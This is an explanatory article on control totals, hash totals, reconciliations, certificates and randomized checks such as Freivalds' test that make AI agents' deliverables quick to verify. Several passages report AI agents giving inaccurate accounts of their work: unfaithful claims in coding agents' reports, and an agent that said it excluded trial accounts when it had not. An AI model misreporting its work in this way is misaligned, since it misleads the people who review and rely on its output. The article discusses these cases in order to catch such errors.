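# Control totals, reconciliations and other built-in checks in work delivered by AI agents

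## What built-in checks are and what they compare

A built-in check is a comparison, included in a finished piece of work, that shows whether a stated condition holds. For example, a line under a list of invoices might read "6 rows, 6 expected", or a balance sheet cell might subtract liabilities and equity from assets, which should give zero. Bookkeepers and punched-card operators used checks like these long before AI. An AI agent can include them in the work it delivers so that the recipient can confirm a few things about it in seconds.

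*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as an AI that plans how to reach a goal, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. Users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the agent pursues it with tools such as a web browser, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The deliverable is the finished workbook, dataset, report or file that the agent hands to the person who asked for it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in much the same way. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of test tasks from 44 occupations, and each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable.

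### Why a reviewer wants something quick

Redoing the work would settle most doubts about a deliverable, but it would leave little reason to delegate the work. Reviewing it carefully is also slow. For 220 of the GDPval tasks, experts estimated that the work took them 404 minutes on average, and expert graders needed about 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts when only its running time was counted, but 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once Patwardhan and colleagues included the time for review and for redoing rejected work.

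In the essay *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) points out that review time alone caps GPT-5's speedup on these tasks at 3.6 times, even if every deliverable is fit to use. Shortening the review raises this cap, but making the model more accurate does not.

Shorter review could simply mean worse review, of course. Lijo's model of checking gives a reason to think it need not. Suppose a reviewer keeps looking for a mistake until further looking costs more than it is worth. Let $\kappa$ be the average number of minutes it takes to find a mistake that is there, $R$ the minutes needed to repair it, and $c$ the minutes it costs later if nobody finds it. As long as the agent errs often enough to be worth checking at all, the share of deliverables that go out with a mistake in them is

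$$\varepsilon = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find a mistake, 10 to repair it and 600 to clean up afterwards, the share is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If something in the deliverable cuts the finding time to 1 minute, the share falls to 1/590, or about 0.17%. The model assumes that a reviewer who looks long enough finds any mistake. A built-in check can reveal only mistakes that change the figures it compares, so other mistakes remain as hard to find as before.

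An agent's report that its work is right may be false, which is a reason to use built-in checks even though trusting the report takes the least effort. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found unfaithful claims in 37.24% of the agents' reports in its sample. In one case, the agent updated the form component the user named and the program built without errors, but a separate set of controls on the same page had not changed. The sample covers programming work, so the rate for workbooks may well differ.

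Reading the agent's log of its own steps is also a weak substitute. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who worked from a long step-by-step display missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on how often they were right. A row of green ticks could likewise raise readers' confidence without improving their accuracy.

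Spreadsheets make this harder because a grid of values hides the formulas behind it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes users having to judge work they never saw being built. It proposes a spreadsheet agent called PISTA, which pauses at each step so that the user can question or correct it. In a study with 16 participants, users detected errors that a review of the finished work would have missed, and the paper concludes that better after-the-fact review is not enough. This is a real objection to relying on built-in checks, which are also a form of after-the-fact review. The objection is strongest where the user can follow the agent as it works. A manager who opens a workbook on Monday that an agent finished on Saturday can only review the finished work.

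For that manager, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires verification to take less effort than uncritical acceptance. Accepting a file takes one click, so a check that takes ten minutes to understand will often go unread.

### The three parts of a check

Every built-in check compares a figure computed from the deliverable with an expected figure. Each check also has a tolerance, which is the largest difference that still counts as agreement.

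For example, an agent receives six invoices and has to enter them in a workbook and divide the cost between two departments. Odd-numbered invoices belong to Sales and even-numbered ones to Operations.

| Invoice number | Amount | Department |
|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 1,200 | Sales |
| 1042 | 850 | Operations |
| 1043 | 2,310 | Sales |
| 1044 | 475 | Operations |
| 1045 | 1,920 | Sales |
| 1046 | 3,245 | Operations |

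The invoice count is 6. The amounts add up to 10,000, of which Sales should bear 5,430 and Operations 4,570. If somebody takes the total of 10,000 from the invoices before the agent starts, it can serve as a control total, which is a sum over a column taken before processing and compared with the same sum afterwards. The invoice numbers add up to 6,261. Accountants call this a hash total, a control total over numbers whose sum has no meaning. According to ACT Wiki's *Hash total*, from the Association of Corporate Treasurers, it detects many errors, such as omissions and duplicate entries, but not all.

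Four checks on the finished workbook would then look like this.

| Check | Computed from the workbook | Expected | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row count | 6 rows | 6 invoices received | 0 |
| Control total | Amount column: 10,000 | Sum taken from the invoices beforehand: 10,000 | 0 |
| Hash total | Invoice number column: 6,261 | Sum taken from the invoices beforehand: 6,261 | 0 |
| Department split | 5,430 + 4,570 = 10,000 | Total of the amount column: 10,000 | 0 |

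A check's usefulness depends mostly on its expected figure. The first three checks use an independent figure, meaning one obtained without using the work under review. If the agent instead adds up the workbook's amount column twice and compares the two sums, they will agree even if the amounts are wrong.

In the department split, by contrast, both figures come from the workbook, and they are connected by an invariant, a relation that must hold if the work is right. The best-known example is that assets equal liabilities plus equity. An invariant is easy to include because it needs no outside number. However, it also holds for many wrong workbooks, since any two departmental figures that add up to 10,000 would satisfy this one.

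The tolerance depends on what the check compares. Counts should match exactly, so their tolerance is zero. Amounts of money sometimes need a small tolerance because of rounding. If a supplier's system keeps fractions of a cent and the workbook rounds each of six amounts to the nearest cent, the two totals can differ by up to 3 cents even when nothing is wrong. A tolerance of 1 cent would then cause false alarms, where the check fails although the work is right. A tolerance of 500 on the total of 10,000 would be too large, because the check would still pass if invoice 1044 were missing entirely.

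When a check fails and the difference is real, someone has to find its source. Reconciling two records of the same thing means explaining the whole difference between them, item by item. The dishonest shortcut is a plug, an entry made only to remove the difference, with no evidence behind it, which makes the check pass but leaves the error in place. Workbooks with dozens of checks often add an overall flag, one cell or line that shows whether every check in the deliverable has passed, so the reviewer can start there.

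### The main families

Checks on counts and totals, like those on the six invoices, compare the number of records and their sum before processing with the same figures afterward.

A checksum is a short value computed from data so that a change in the data is likely to change the value. If the sender and the recipient of a file compute the same checksum, the file very probably arrived unchanged, but its contents may have been wrong before it was sent.

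A reconciliation compares the deliverable with a separate record of the same thing, as when a company checks its cash book against its bank statement. The two totals can differ in a good reconciliation, provided that listed items, such as a cheque that has not cleared, account for the entire difference.

Unit checks test whether the currency, scale and sign of figures match their labels. A column headed "thousands" that contains figures in dollars can add up correctly and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

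A cross-estimate is a rough second calculation of a result, using other inputs or another method. If a supplier's invoices averaged 1,650 last quarter, six new ones should total about 9,900, so a reported total of 10,000 is believable but 100,000 is not. Because the estimate won't match the total exactly, the check needs a wide tolerance, perhaps 20% here, and can detect only large errors.

A format test belongs to none of these families, although people easily mistake it for a check on the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a website where every change from an agent arrives in a validated format, but notes that this validation provides no evidence that the change is correct.

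### From ledgers to batch tickets

Double-entry bookkeeping has a built-in check because each transaction is recorded as both a debit and a credit, so total debits must equal total credits. As ledgers grew, businesses added another check. IBM's *General Information Manual General Ledger* (1960) describes how they moved the details of each account into separate subsidiary ledgers and carried only the totals to a control account in the general ledger. The details then had to add up to the figure in the control account.

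Punched cards gave clerks a new reason to compare totals. A clerk typed the contents of each document onto a card, and machines sorted, added and printed the cards in batches. Cards could go missing and clerks could mistype, and it was impractical to check thousands of cards against the paper documents. *Principles of Punched Card Data Processing* (Van Ness, 1962) has a chapter on the subject, "Controls - The Key to Accuracy".

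IBM's *Document and Accounting Controls* (1961), an 18-page manual for punched-card, tape and disk systems, explains how the comparison worked. The department that sent a batch of documents recorded the number of documents on a ticket that travelled with them, so that sender and receiver could both account for every one. For a stronger control, somebody also added up a field that appeared on every document, such as an amount, quantity, item code or account number. The manual already calls totals of codes and account numbers "hash" totals. The machine added up the same field as it processed the cards, and the operator compared the two totals. The machine could often do its adding during the normal run, without taking extra time.

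The manual also covers checks that need no outside total. One, crossfooting, adds across the columns of a report. In the manual's sample payroll register, total earnings of 2,405.79 have to equal four totals for taxes and other deductions (328.99, 11.35, 27.77 and 5.96) plus net pay of 2,031.72, and they do. In another, zero balancing, the machine subtracts each detail item and adds the summary figure. An invoice from W B Archer has detail items of 41.20 and 33.05 and a summary figure of 74.25, which leaves zero.

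When nobody can work out a total in advance, the manual suggests repeating the multiplication with the two factors swapped. It also describes reasonableness tests, which compare a result with an upper and sometimes a lower limit, and comparing this period's payroll with the last period's. These are early checks similar to the cross-estimate.

IBM's advice on designing controls is still relevant, though its machines are outdated. It told readers to build controls into a procedure while planning it, include only those that met a need, and weigh each control's cost against its value.

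IBM reused the definitions of the item count, the control total and the "hash" total almost word for word in the user manual for its 1130 computer, and US bank payment files still use all three. *ACH File Overview*, Nacha's guide for developers working with the American network for transfers between bank accounts, describes a control record that closes each batch with the number of entries, their dollar total and a hash total. Another record does the same for the whole file. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a 2024 draft from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), also includes among its examples accounting for transactions in numerical sequence and comparing file totals with control accounts.

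Batch controls required somebody to count the items and add up the amounts before processing began. When computers started to process transactions as they arrived, an undated IBM study, *In Line Electronic Accounting Internal Control and Audit Trail*, noted that it might not be practical or economical to hold up the work just to establish totals in advance. Work for AI agents often arrives without such totals too. A user attaches a folder of invoices to a request, with no ticket recording that there are six and that they total 10,000. Somebody then has to take those figures from the invoices or find them in another record, such as the supplier's statement.

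## Choosing checks from the ways the work can be wrong

When a request doesn't include totals, it is better for an agent to start from a list of the ways the finished work could be wrong than to add whatever checks come easily, such as a row count and a sum. For each possible error, the agent (or the person briefing it) looks for a relation that the error would break and works out where the expected figure would come from. It then considers how much work the check would take and how many false alarms it would cause.

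In a small example job, two canteens place the same order every month, and their supplier changes its prices monthly. A crate of rice costs 10 in January and 17 in February, and a crate of oil costs 10 in January and 5 in February. An agent receives one file of orders and one file of prices, and must work out what each canteen pays each month. The last two columns show the correct answer.

| Canteen | Crates of rice | Crates of oil | January cost | February cost |
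|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 2 | 3 | 50 | 49 |
| West | 3 | 4 | 70 | 71 |

A first list of errors and checks might look like this.

| Possible error | Relation it would break | Source of the expected figure | Cost and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves out a canteen | Canteens in the result = canteens in the order file | A count of the order file | Almost free, no false alarms |
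| One cost is wrong | Total cost in a month = total crates × that month's prices | The two input files: 5 × 10 + 7 × 10 = 120 for January | One formula per month, false alarms only from rounding |
| The agent swaps the two months | East's January cost = 2 × 10 + 3 × 10 = 50 | The two input files | One formula, no false alarms |
| The price file is out of date | January cost = the supplier's January invoices | A document from outside the job | Somebody has to fetch the invoices, and the check fails whenever a delivery differed from the order |

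The second row shows how to get a control total when nobody has supplied one. Adding up the crates first and then multiplying by the prices takes two multiplications per month, even with 200 canteens. The resulting 120 is independent of the agent's cost table but depends on the price file. If that file is out of date, the table and the expected figure will be wrong by the same amount, so the check will pass and only the supplier's invoices would reveal the problem.

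Some errors break no relation at all. If the user wanted costs including tax, for instance, the table above would pass all four checks.

### What a check can detect

Let $x$ stand for the correct figures and $e$ for the changes that an error makes to them, so that the deliverable contains $x+e$. A check computes some function $f$ of the figures and compares the result with the expected value $f(x)$. With a tolerance of zero, the error passes exactly when

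$$f(x+e) = f(x).$$

If $f$ is a sum, then $f(x+e)$ is the sum of $x$ plus the sum of $e$, so the error passes exactly when the changes add up to zero. A single wrong figure can never pass, but two wrong figures pass if one is too high by as much as the other is too low.

Two unrelated typing slips would rarely cancel out in a total, but some kinds of error always do. An agent that books a cost to the wrong canteen understates one row and overstates another by the same amount, so the total stays right however large the cost is. It helps to think about how errors arise before choosing checks, because a grand total can't detect misallocated costs.

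A row count is an even coarser check, because it ignores the amounts. A tolerance of $t$ also lets more errors through, because a control total then passes whenever the changes add up to between $-t$ and $t$.

All of this assumes that the expected value is $f(x)$, computed from correct data. If the same error also affects the expected value, as with the outdated price file, the formula no longer applies and the check may miss errors it would otherwise catch.

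A new check helps only if it catches an error that the existing checks miss. In the canteen job, the agent could check four totals, one for each canteen and one for each month. The fourth check adds nothing, because if the totals for East, West and January are right, the February total must be right too.

Three separate conditions on four figures still leave one pattern of error undetected, in which two diagonally opposite costs rise by some amount and the other two fall by the same amount. Swapping the two months in this example produces this pattern. East's costs change from 50 and 49 to 49 and 50, and West's from 70 and 71 to 71 and 70. The canteen totals remain 99 and 141. Both months happen to total 120, so the month totals don't change either.

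*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) discusses a scheme by Huang and Abraham that carries row and column sums through a computation to detect hardware faults. The scheme is good at finding a single wrong cell, since the cell lies where the failing row and column cross. But it can miss swapped columns, which the paper describes as a commonly observed memory fault.

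Row and column totals leave more patterns of error undetected as tables grow. A table of 12 rows and 12 columns has 144 figures and 24 row and column totals, of which 23 are independent. That leaves 121 independent patterns of error that no total detects. Detecting every error with sums alone would take as many independent sums as there are figures, which is no easier than checking every figure.

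### Checks that nearly settle correctness

Every check so far tests a necessary condition, which all correct work meets but some wrong work meets too. A few checks come close to testing a sufficient condition, which only correct work meets. For example, you can check that $a - b = c$ by adding $b$ to $c$, because the sum equals $a$ if and only if $c$ is correct.

Sorting is a more useful example. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article on programs that supply evidence for their own results, covers it in detail. If a program has to sort the numbers 30, 10, 20, one obvious check is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. The incorrect output 10, 25, 25 passes this check, and it also has the right count, three, and the right total, 60.

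This output fails the requirement that it contain the same numbers as the input. Checking that from scratch takes about as much work as sorting. So in the article, the program also outputs a second list, called a certificate, that gives each number's position in the input. For the correct output 10, 20, 30, the certificate is 2, 3, 1. A short validator then confirms that the output is in order, that each position appears exactly once and that each number matches the one at its stated position in the input. Any output that passes these checks is correctly sorted.

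An agent that sorts or regroups a customer list can make its work checkable by keeping the source row number beside each row. A formula can then confirm that every source row appears once and that its contents match. The check fails if the agent dropped, duplicated or altered a row. It can't show whether the user wanted the list sorted by date or by amount, because it proves only that the output meets a stated specification.

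The agent can safely write the certificate itself, since a wrong certificate will fail. But the validator has to be trustworthy, so *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* keeps it separate from the program and simple enough to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that it does its job. When a certificate fails, the mistake may be in the work or only in the certificate, but either is worth investigating.

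### Freivalds' test

The canteen costs are the matrix product of the table of orders and the table of prices. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for such products that can come as close to certainty as the user likes. To test whether $AB = C$ for tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the user tosses a coin for each column of $C$, writes the results as a vector $r$ of zeros and ones, and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Computing $Br$ first avoids multiplying two full tables.

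For the canteens, this means tossing a coin for each month and adding up only the months that come up heads. The expected figures come from the orders and the sum of the prices in those months. Here are the four possible outcomes when the agent has swapped January and February.

| Months included | Expected costs (East, West) | Costs in the swapped table (East, West) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Passes |
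| January | 50, 70 | 49, 71 | Fails |
| February | 49, 71 | 50, 70 | Fails |
| Both | 99, 141 | 99, 141 | Passes |

The last line is the ordinary canteen total, which missed the swap before. A random choice of months catches it half the time.

No wrong product does better than this at escaping the test. The lecture notes by Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, give a short proof. Let $D = AB - C$. If the product is wrong, $D$ has at least one entry $d_{ij}$ that isn't zero. For the test to miss the error, every entry of $Dr$ must be zero, including the one in row $i$:

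$$d_{ij}r_j + \sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik}r_k = 0.$$

Once all the coins except the one for column $j$ have been tossed, the sum on the right of the plus sign is fixed, so only one value of $r_j$ can make the whole expression zero. A fair coin gives $r_j$ that value at most half the time, so each random vector misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2.

A correct product always passes, at least in exact arithmetic, so repeating the test adds no false alarms. After $k$ independent rounds, the probability of missing a wrong product is at most $1/2^k$. Ten rounds bring it below one in a thousand, and twenty below one in a million. Alexandrova and Lei also note that drawing the numbers from a larger range makes each round more likely to catch a wrong product. By the same argument, a round using random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have at most a one in a thousand chance of missing it.

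Each round takes about $3n^2$ multiplications. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, that is 3 million, compared with a billion to recompute the product by the schoolbook method. Faster ways of multiplying exist, but for very large tables they still take more work than checking. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that the work of multiplying grows roughly as $n^{2.25}$ even with the best possible method. The work of checking grows roughly as $n^2$, which *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) calls essentially the best possible.

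The guarantee holds only if the coin tosses are independent of the error. If the agent chooses the months once and fixes them in the workbook, the check is an ordinary partial total and can miss the same errors. The reviewer should draw the random numbers after the agent has finished. In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum suggest that checkers in real-time systems could generate and store their random bits in advance. This would also work with an agent, provided that the agent can't read the stored bits.

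Rounding is the other complication. It may make a correct product differ slightly from the expected one, so the test needs a tolerance. Ji and colleagues replace the zeros and ones with normally distributed random numbers. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product then passes with probability zero. With rounding, some wrong products can still pass, most likely those with small errors.

Freivalds' test fits into the more general theory of program checkers, an idea Blum and Kannan (1989) introduced in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Blum and Kannan (1995) is a journal version with nearly the same title. In Mori and Itoh's summary of the definition, a checker must very probably answer "correct" on any input if the program is correct, and "incorrect" on any input for which the program gives a wrong answer. The checker may run the program on other inputs to help it decide.

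The first condition limits false alarms and the second limits missed errors, and a checker has to meet both. The definition also suits deliverables because it concerns one answer at a time. Someone who receives a workbook needs that workbook to be right, and doesn't need to know whether the agent would do as well on the next job.

Unlike sorting and multiplying, a sales forecast or a summary of a company's accounts has no precise definition of a right answer. Most of what agents deliver can be checked only against necessary conditions, so it matters how many errors a reasonable set of them catches.

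### Fifteen rules on company accounts

Panda (2026) measured this for financial statements in *FINVERBENCH*. The test set starts with a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement from the annual filing of each of 43 large American companies. Panda changed one figure at a time, mostly by between 0.5% and 20%, to produce 1,942 sets of statements with one error each. Including the 43 correct sets, there are 1,985 in total.

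A simple program tested 15 accounting relations on each set, for example that assets equal liabilities plus equity. With a tolerance of 0.01%, it caught 1,026 of the errors, or 52.8%, and raised no false alarms.

| Kind of error | Errors | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-statement, such as net income that differs between two statements | 738 | 738 | 100% |
| Arithmetic, such as items that don't add up to their subtotal | 516 | 160 | 31.0% |
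| Year-over-year, such as an altered balance from the previous year | 516 | 73 | 14.2% |
| Magnitude, where any one figure changes by a set percentage | 172 | 55 | 32.0% |

The program caught every cross-statement error because each one changes either net income on the income statement or closing cash on the cash flow statement, and the program compares both figures with their counterparts on another statement. It caught only 288 of the 1,204 other errors, or about 24%. The overall figure of 52.8% therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors chosen for Panda.

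At the tightest tolerance, the program caught roughly the same share of errors below 1% as of errors above 20%. If none of the 15 relations uses a company's inventory, then $f(x+e) = f(x)$ and the program misses the error, whether the inventory is wrong by 0.5% or by 20%. If one of them does use it, almost any change will exceed a tolerance of 0.01%.

It helps to list the figures the reader will rely on and mark which checks use each one. In the canteen job, every cost counts toward a canteen total and a month total. A sentence under the table gives oil's share of spending as 44%, but that percentage isn't used in either total, so it could be wildly wrong without any check failing.

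Widening the tolerance made the program much worse.

| Tolerance | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.8% |
| 0.1% | 52.5% |
| 1% | 38.6% |
| 5% | 21.5% |
| 10% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |

A percentage tolerance on a total can be large enough to hide a missing item. For the six invoices, a 5% tolerance is 500, which would let invoice 1044 go missing unnoticed. It is usually better to allow only the difference that rounding can cause, which does not grow with the size of the total.

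In Panda's test, wider tolerances brought no benefit because there were no false alarms to remove. The absence of false alarms resulted from how Panda prepared the data. Where a company's filing lacked a figure such as total liabilities, Panda calculated it from the others, so the relation held exactly. Panda also discarded companies whose source data were inconsistent. The same 15 rules would probably raise some false alarms on ordinary accounts.

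The errors are artificial too. Each set contains a single random change, whereas real misstatements often involve several figures adjusted together, such as inflated revenue with costs raised to match. According to Panda, these are probably harder to detect.

### When more rules make things worse

When Panda added rules to the program, extending it from 15 relations to 30, the catch rate rose from 52.8% to 100%, but the program also raised a false alarm on all 43 correct sets.

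One added rule required capital expenditure to equal cash from investing. Investing cash flows also include acquisitions and sales of investments, which Panda's data left out, so the two figures could differ by more than 1,000% even in correct accounts. A checker that fails everything catches every error, but it can't tell correct accounts from incorrect ones.

Most real choices lie between these extremes, and a rule with some false alarms can still be worth having. Suppose 10 of 100 workbooks contain an error. Existing checks catch 5 of them and never flag correct work. A new rule would catch 3 more, but would also flag 18 of the 90 correct workbooks. The reviewer would then get 26 alarms, of which 8 are real. If each alarm takes 10 minutes to investigate, the extra 21 alarms take 210 minutes. Using Lijo's example figure of 600 minutes lost to an error that nobody finds, catching 3 more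 saves about 1,800 minutes.

On these numbers, the new rule is easily worth adding. But this assumes that the reviewer gives the 26th alarm the same attention as the first, even after finding that more than two thirds of them were false. If the reviewer starts dismissing alarms without investigating them, they may also miss the 5 errors that the old checks caught reliably.

Most of the language models tested in Panda were poor at judging which differences matter, even though some knowledge of accounting should help with this. Each of the 14 models received a checklist of relations and 105 sets of statements, 43 of them correct and 62 with an error. Seven of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every correct set as wrong, and two more flagged 41 of the 43. Google's Gemma 3 27B raised false alarms on about a fifth of the correct sets, but it caught only half of the errors.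 Only Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than several of the models that flagged everything, caught all 62 errors without a false alarm.

Even that result somewhat overstates how well the model detects errors, because Panda's changes had left telltale decimals, such as 534.66 million in a statement where every other figure was a whole number of millions. After Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. Anyone who plants errors to test a set of checks should round them to match the surrounding figures.

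Panda reviewed the 41 false alarms that GPT-4.1 raised and found that 39 pointed to real differences that weren't errors, so bad arithmetic was seldom the cause. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory, got 18.2 billion dollars, and raised an alarm because total current assets were 35.0 billion. The other 16.8 billion was in current assets that the simplified statement didn't list.

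The prompt was partly responsible, because its checklist included testing exactly this sum. Panda also wrote a version that warns about missing items, but has not compared the models on it. The runs were from March to May 2026, and newer models may well do better. Still, a calculator would not have helped, because the sums were already right.

A rule that fails for this reason can often be replaced with a weaker one. For example, the check can require that the sum of cash, receivables and inventory not exceed total current assets, rather than equal them. This causes no false alarms for Cisco or any other company where the items the rule leaves out are all positive, but it catches only errors large enough to push the sum above the total.

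The stronger fix is to get the missing items from the full accounts and include them in the sum, so that the check is exact again. Their amount has to come from the accounts, because subtracting 18.2 from 35.0 would only produce a plug, a figure that makes the total match even if the other items are wrong.

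## Row counts, control totals and hash totals

It is easiest to take an expected figure from the source before the work starts, when no step has had a chance to change it. Clerks who processed documents in batches did this in a fixed order. An agent can follow the same order with a folder of invoices or a data file:

1. Before processing anything, record the number of rows in the source, the total of an amount column and the hash total of an identifying number.
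2. Compute the same figures again after every step that could add, remove or change rows.
3. Account for every row, so that rows in = rows out + rows rejected, with a reason for each rejection.
4. Compare the finished deliverable with the figures from the source, and look into any difference before handing it over.

A chapter on batch processing from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong advises taking the totals close to when the documents are created or received. If an agent instead counts the rows only after loading a file into a workbook, its final count will match the first even if half the file was lost in loading.

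The USDOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Select Application Controls Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons's Sentry Database* (2003) reprints the GAO's guidelines for auditing such systems. The guidelines call for a control sheet with the date, a batch number, the submitter's name, and the count and total. For transactions that arrive one at a time, they suggest taking the count and total over a period such as a day, which would also suit an agent that processes invoices as they come in.

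Scanned invoices need more care than data files. An agent can count them without reading them, but it has to read the amounts to add them up. If it misreads 1,920 as 1,290 and uses that reading for both the control total and the workbook, the totals will agree despite the error. So the control total has to come from a second reading or another document.

Recomputing the totals after every step helps locate an error. If the total is right after the third step and wrong after the fourth, the fault is in the fourth. Auditors call these run-to-run totals, and they are still standard practice. The State of Indiana's *Information Technology Controls* tells agencies to reconcile their output totals with both the input totals and the run-to-run totals. Under the GAO guidelines, a batch that is out of balance should go no further until someone has investigated and resolved the difference.

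### Trying errors on the six invoices

The table shows what happens to each figure when the agent makes one mistake with the six invoices from the first section. The last column gives the totals for Sales and Operations.

| Error | Count | Control total | Hash total | Sales / Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10,000 | 6,261 | 5,430 / 4,570 |
| Invoice 1044 is missing | 5 | 9,525 | 5,217 | 5,430 / 4,095 |
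| A second copy of 1042 replaces 1044 | 6 | 10,375 | 6,259 | 5,430 / 4,945 |
| Invoice 1045 has 1,290 instead of 1,920 | 6 | 9,370 | 6,261 | 4,800 / 4,570 |
| 1041 and 1042 have each other's amounts | 6 | 10,000 | 6,261 | 5,080 / 4,920 |
| 1046 goes to Sales instead of Operations | 6 | 10,000 | 6,261 | 8,675 / 1,325 |

A missing invoice changes the row count, the control total and the hash total, and the differences identify it. If the hash total is short by 1,044 and the control total by 475, the missing invoice is number 1044, for an amount of 475. If two invoices are missing, the hash total alone may not identify them. A shortfall of 2,087 could be invoices 1041 and 1046, 1042 and 1045, or 1043 and 1044. The shortfall in the control total shows which pair is missing, because the pairs' amounts add up to 4,445, 2,770 and 2,785 respectively.

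A document count stays the same when one invoice replaces another. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong treats a document count as the minimum check for completeness, and it is too coarse if documents have several lines. If six invoices have 40 lines in total, an agent could enter all six and still skip a line, so a line count is needed as well.

In the replacement example, the hash total is off by only 2 because the two invoice numbers are close together, so even a small tolerance would hide the error. Even with no tolerance, the hash total can still miss a replacement. If second copies of 1043 and 1044 replace 1042 and 1045, the count is still 6 and the hash total still 6,261. The control total is then 10,015, so a tolerance of 20 on the amounts would let this error through all three checks.

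For invoices with consecutive numbers, a sequence check is more informative than a hash total. It sorts the numbers and lists any that are missing, repeated or outside the expected range. In this example, it would report 1042 and 1043 missing only if they were, regardless of the sums. It works less well when the numbers have legitimate gaps, as they will if the supplier also invoices other customers.

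The typing error changes only the control total, which is 630 too low. This difference is divisible by 9, which hints that somebody swapped two digits. If the correct amount has the digit $a$ in the hundreds place and $b$ in the tens place, swapping them changes the amount by

$$(100a + 10b) - (100b + 10a) = 90(a-b).$$

A difference of 630 means $a-b$ is 7. The reviewer can look for an amount in the workbook whose tens digit is 7 higher than its hundreds digit, and 1,290 is the only one.

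Divisibility by 9 is only a hint, because about one in nine differences would be divisible by 9 by chance. An extra zero also produces a difference divisible by 9. For example, entering 850 as 8,500 makes the total 7,650 too high, which is 9 times 850.

The last two errors in the table pass all three checks, because the same invoices and amounts are still there. Some of the checksums in the next section can catch swapped values.

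### What subtotals add

Department totals would reveal both errors, but only if the expected figures come from a source other than the workbook's department column. The department split from the first section still passes in both cases because it only tests whether the two departments add up to 10,000.

Here the department totals can be calculated from the user's rule, which assigns odd-numbered invoices to Sales. Adding up those invoices in the source gives 5,430 for Sales, whatever the agent entered in the department column. A separate record of what each department ordered could also reveal a mistake in the rule.

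Subtotals also narrow the search for the error when a control total fails. With 6,000 invoices across 40 departments, a wrong department total leaves about 150 rows to check instead of all 6,000.

Some errors still go undetected. If the amounts for invoices 1041 and 1043 are swapped, every figure in the table stays the same, because both invoices belong to Sales.

### Accounting for every row

Many jobs are supposed to remove rows, so the final count shouldn't match the source count. If the user wants only the invoices over 2,000, the agent can account for the invoices it removed.

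| Group | Rows | Amount | Sum of invoice numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 6 | 10,000 | 6,261 |
| Kept, over 2,000 | 2 | 5,555 | 2,089 |
| Left out, 2,000 or less | 4 | 4,445 | 4,172 |

An agent that filters rows has to count the excluded rows by testing rows against the opposite condition. If it starts with 6 rows, keeps 2 and subtracts to get 4 excluded, the counts will always balance, because the 4 is a plug, a figure calculated to make them balance.

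In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, a row with a blank amount satisfies neither "over 2,000" nor "2,000 or less". If the amount of invoice 1044 is blank, the query keeps 2 rows and leaves out 3, which adds up to 5 rows instead of 6. The agent can then list the missing row under a separate reason, such as "no amount".

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the same relation to catch online services that ignore a filter. The software around the agent requests a count of the records that match the filter, a count of those that don't, and a count with no filter applied. The first two should add up to the third. If a service with six invoices ignores the filter, it returns 6 each time, so the first two counts add up to 12 instead of 6. If the check fails twice, the software removes the count from the response and instructs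 the agent not to guess it.

This confirms that the filter worked, but the agent may have chosen the wrong filter or forgotten one. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it had excluded trial accounts when its query had included them. A list of rejected row counts by reason would help catch this error, because it would have either no line for trial accounts or a count of zero.

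The relation changes slightly for other kinds of work. If an agent receives 15 new customers to add to a list of 500 and rejects 3 as duplicates, the updated list should have 500 + 12 = 512 rows. If it summarises invoices by department, each line of the summary can include the number of invoices it covers. Sales and Operations have 3 each, so the column should add up to 6.

*Agents Propose, Code Verifies, Humans Decide* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) applies row accounting to scientific data on a much larger scale. AI agents propose how to organise the data, while ordinary code checks the proposals and loads the rows. After each batch, the rows loaded plus the rows set aside must equal the rows prepared for loading. If they don't, the code undoes the batch. In one dataset, 6,274,723 of 6,274,741 values loaded. The system set aside the other 18, recording that they were Excel error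 codes. Across four datasets, 45.1 million values balanced exactly.

Another of the datasets shows how rows can disappear without an error message. It has 151 subjects in seven files, and the subject numbers restart at 1 in each file. A loader that keeps one row per subject number would end up with 30 subjects and link most samples to the wrong person. The database would accept the result, but comparing 151 with 30 would show that 121 subjects were unaccounted for.

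The reasons for setting rows aside can also point to a fault in the source. When Rankothge and colleagues loaded an earlier version of one dataset, the system set aside 32,453 distinct rows as duplicates because the file lacked the columns that told them apart.

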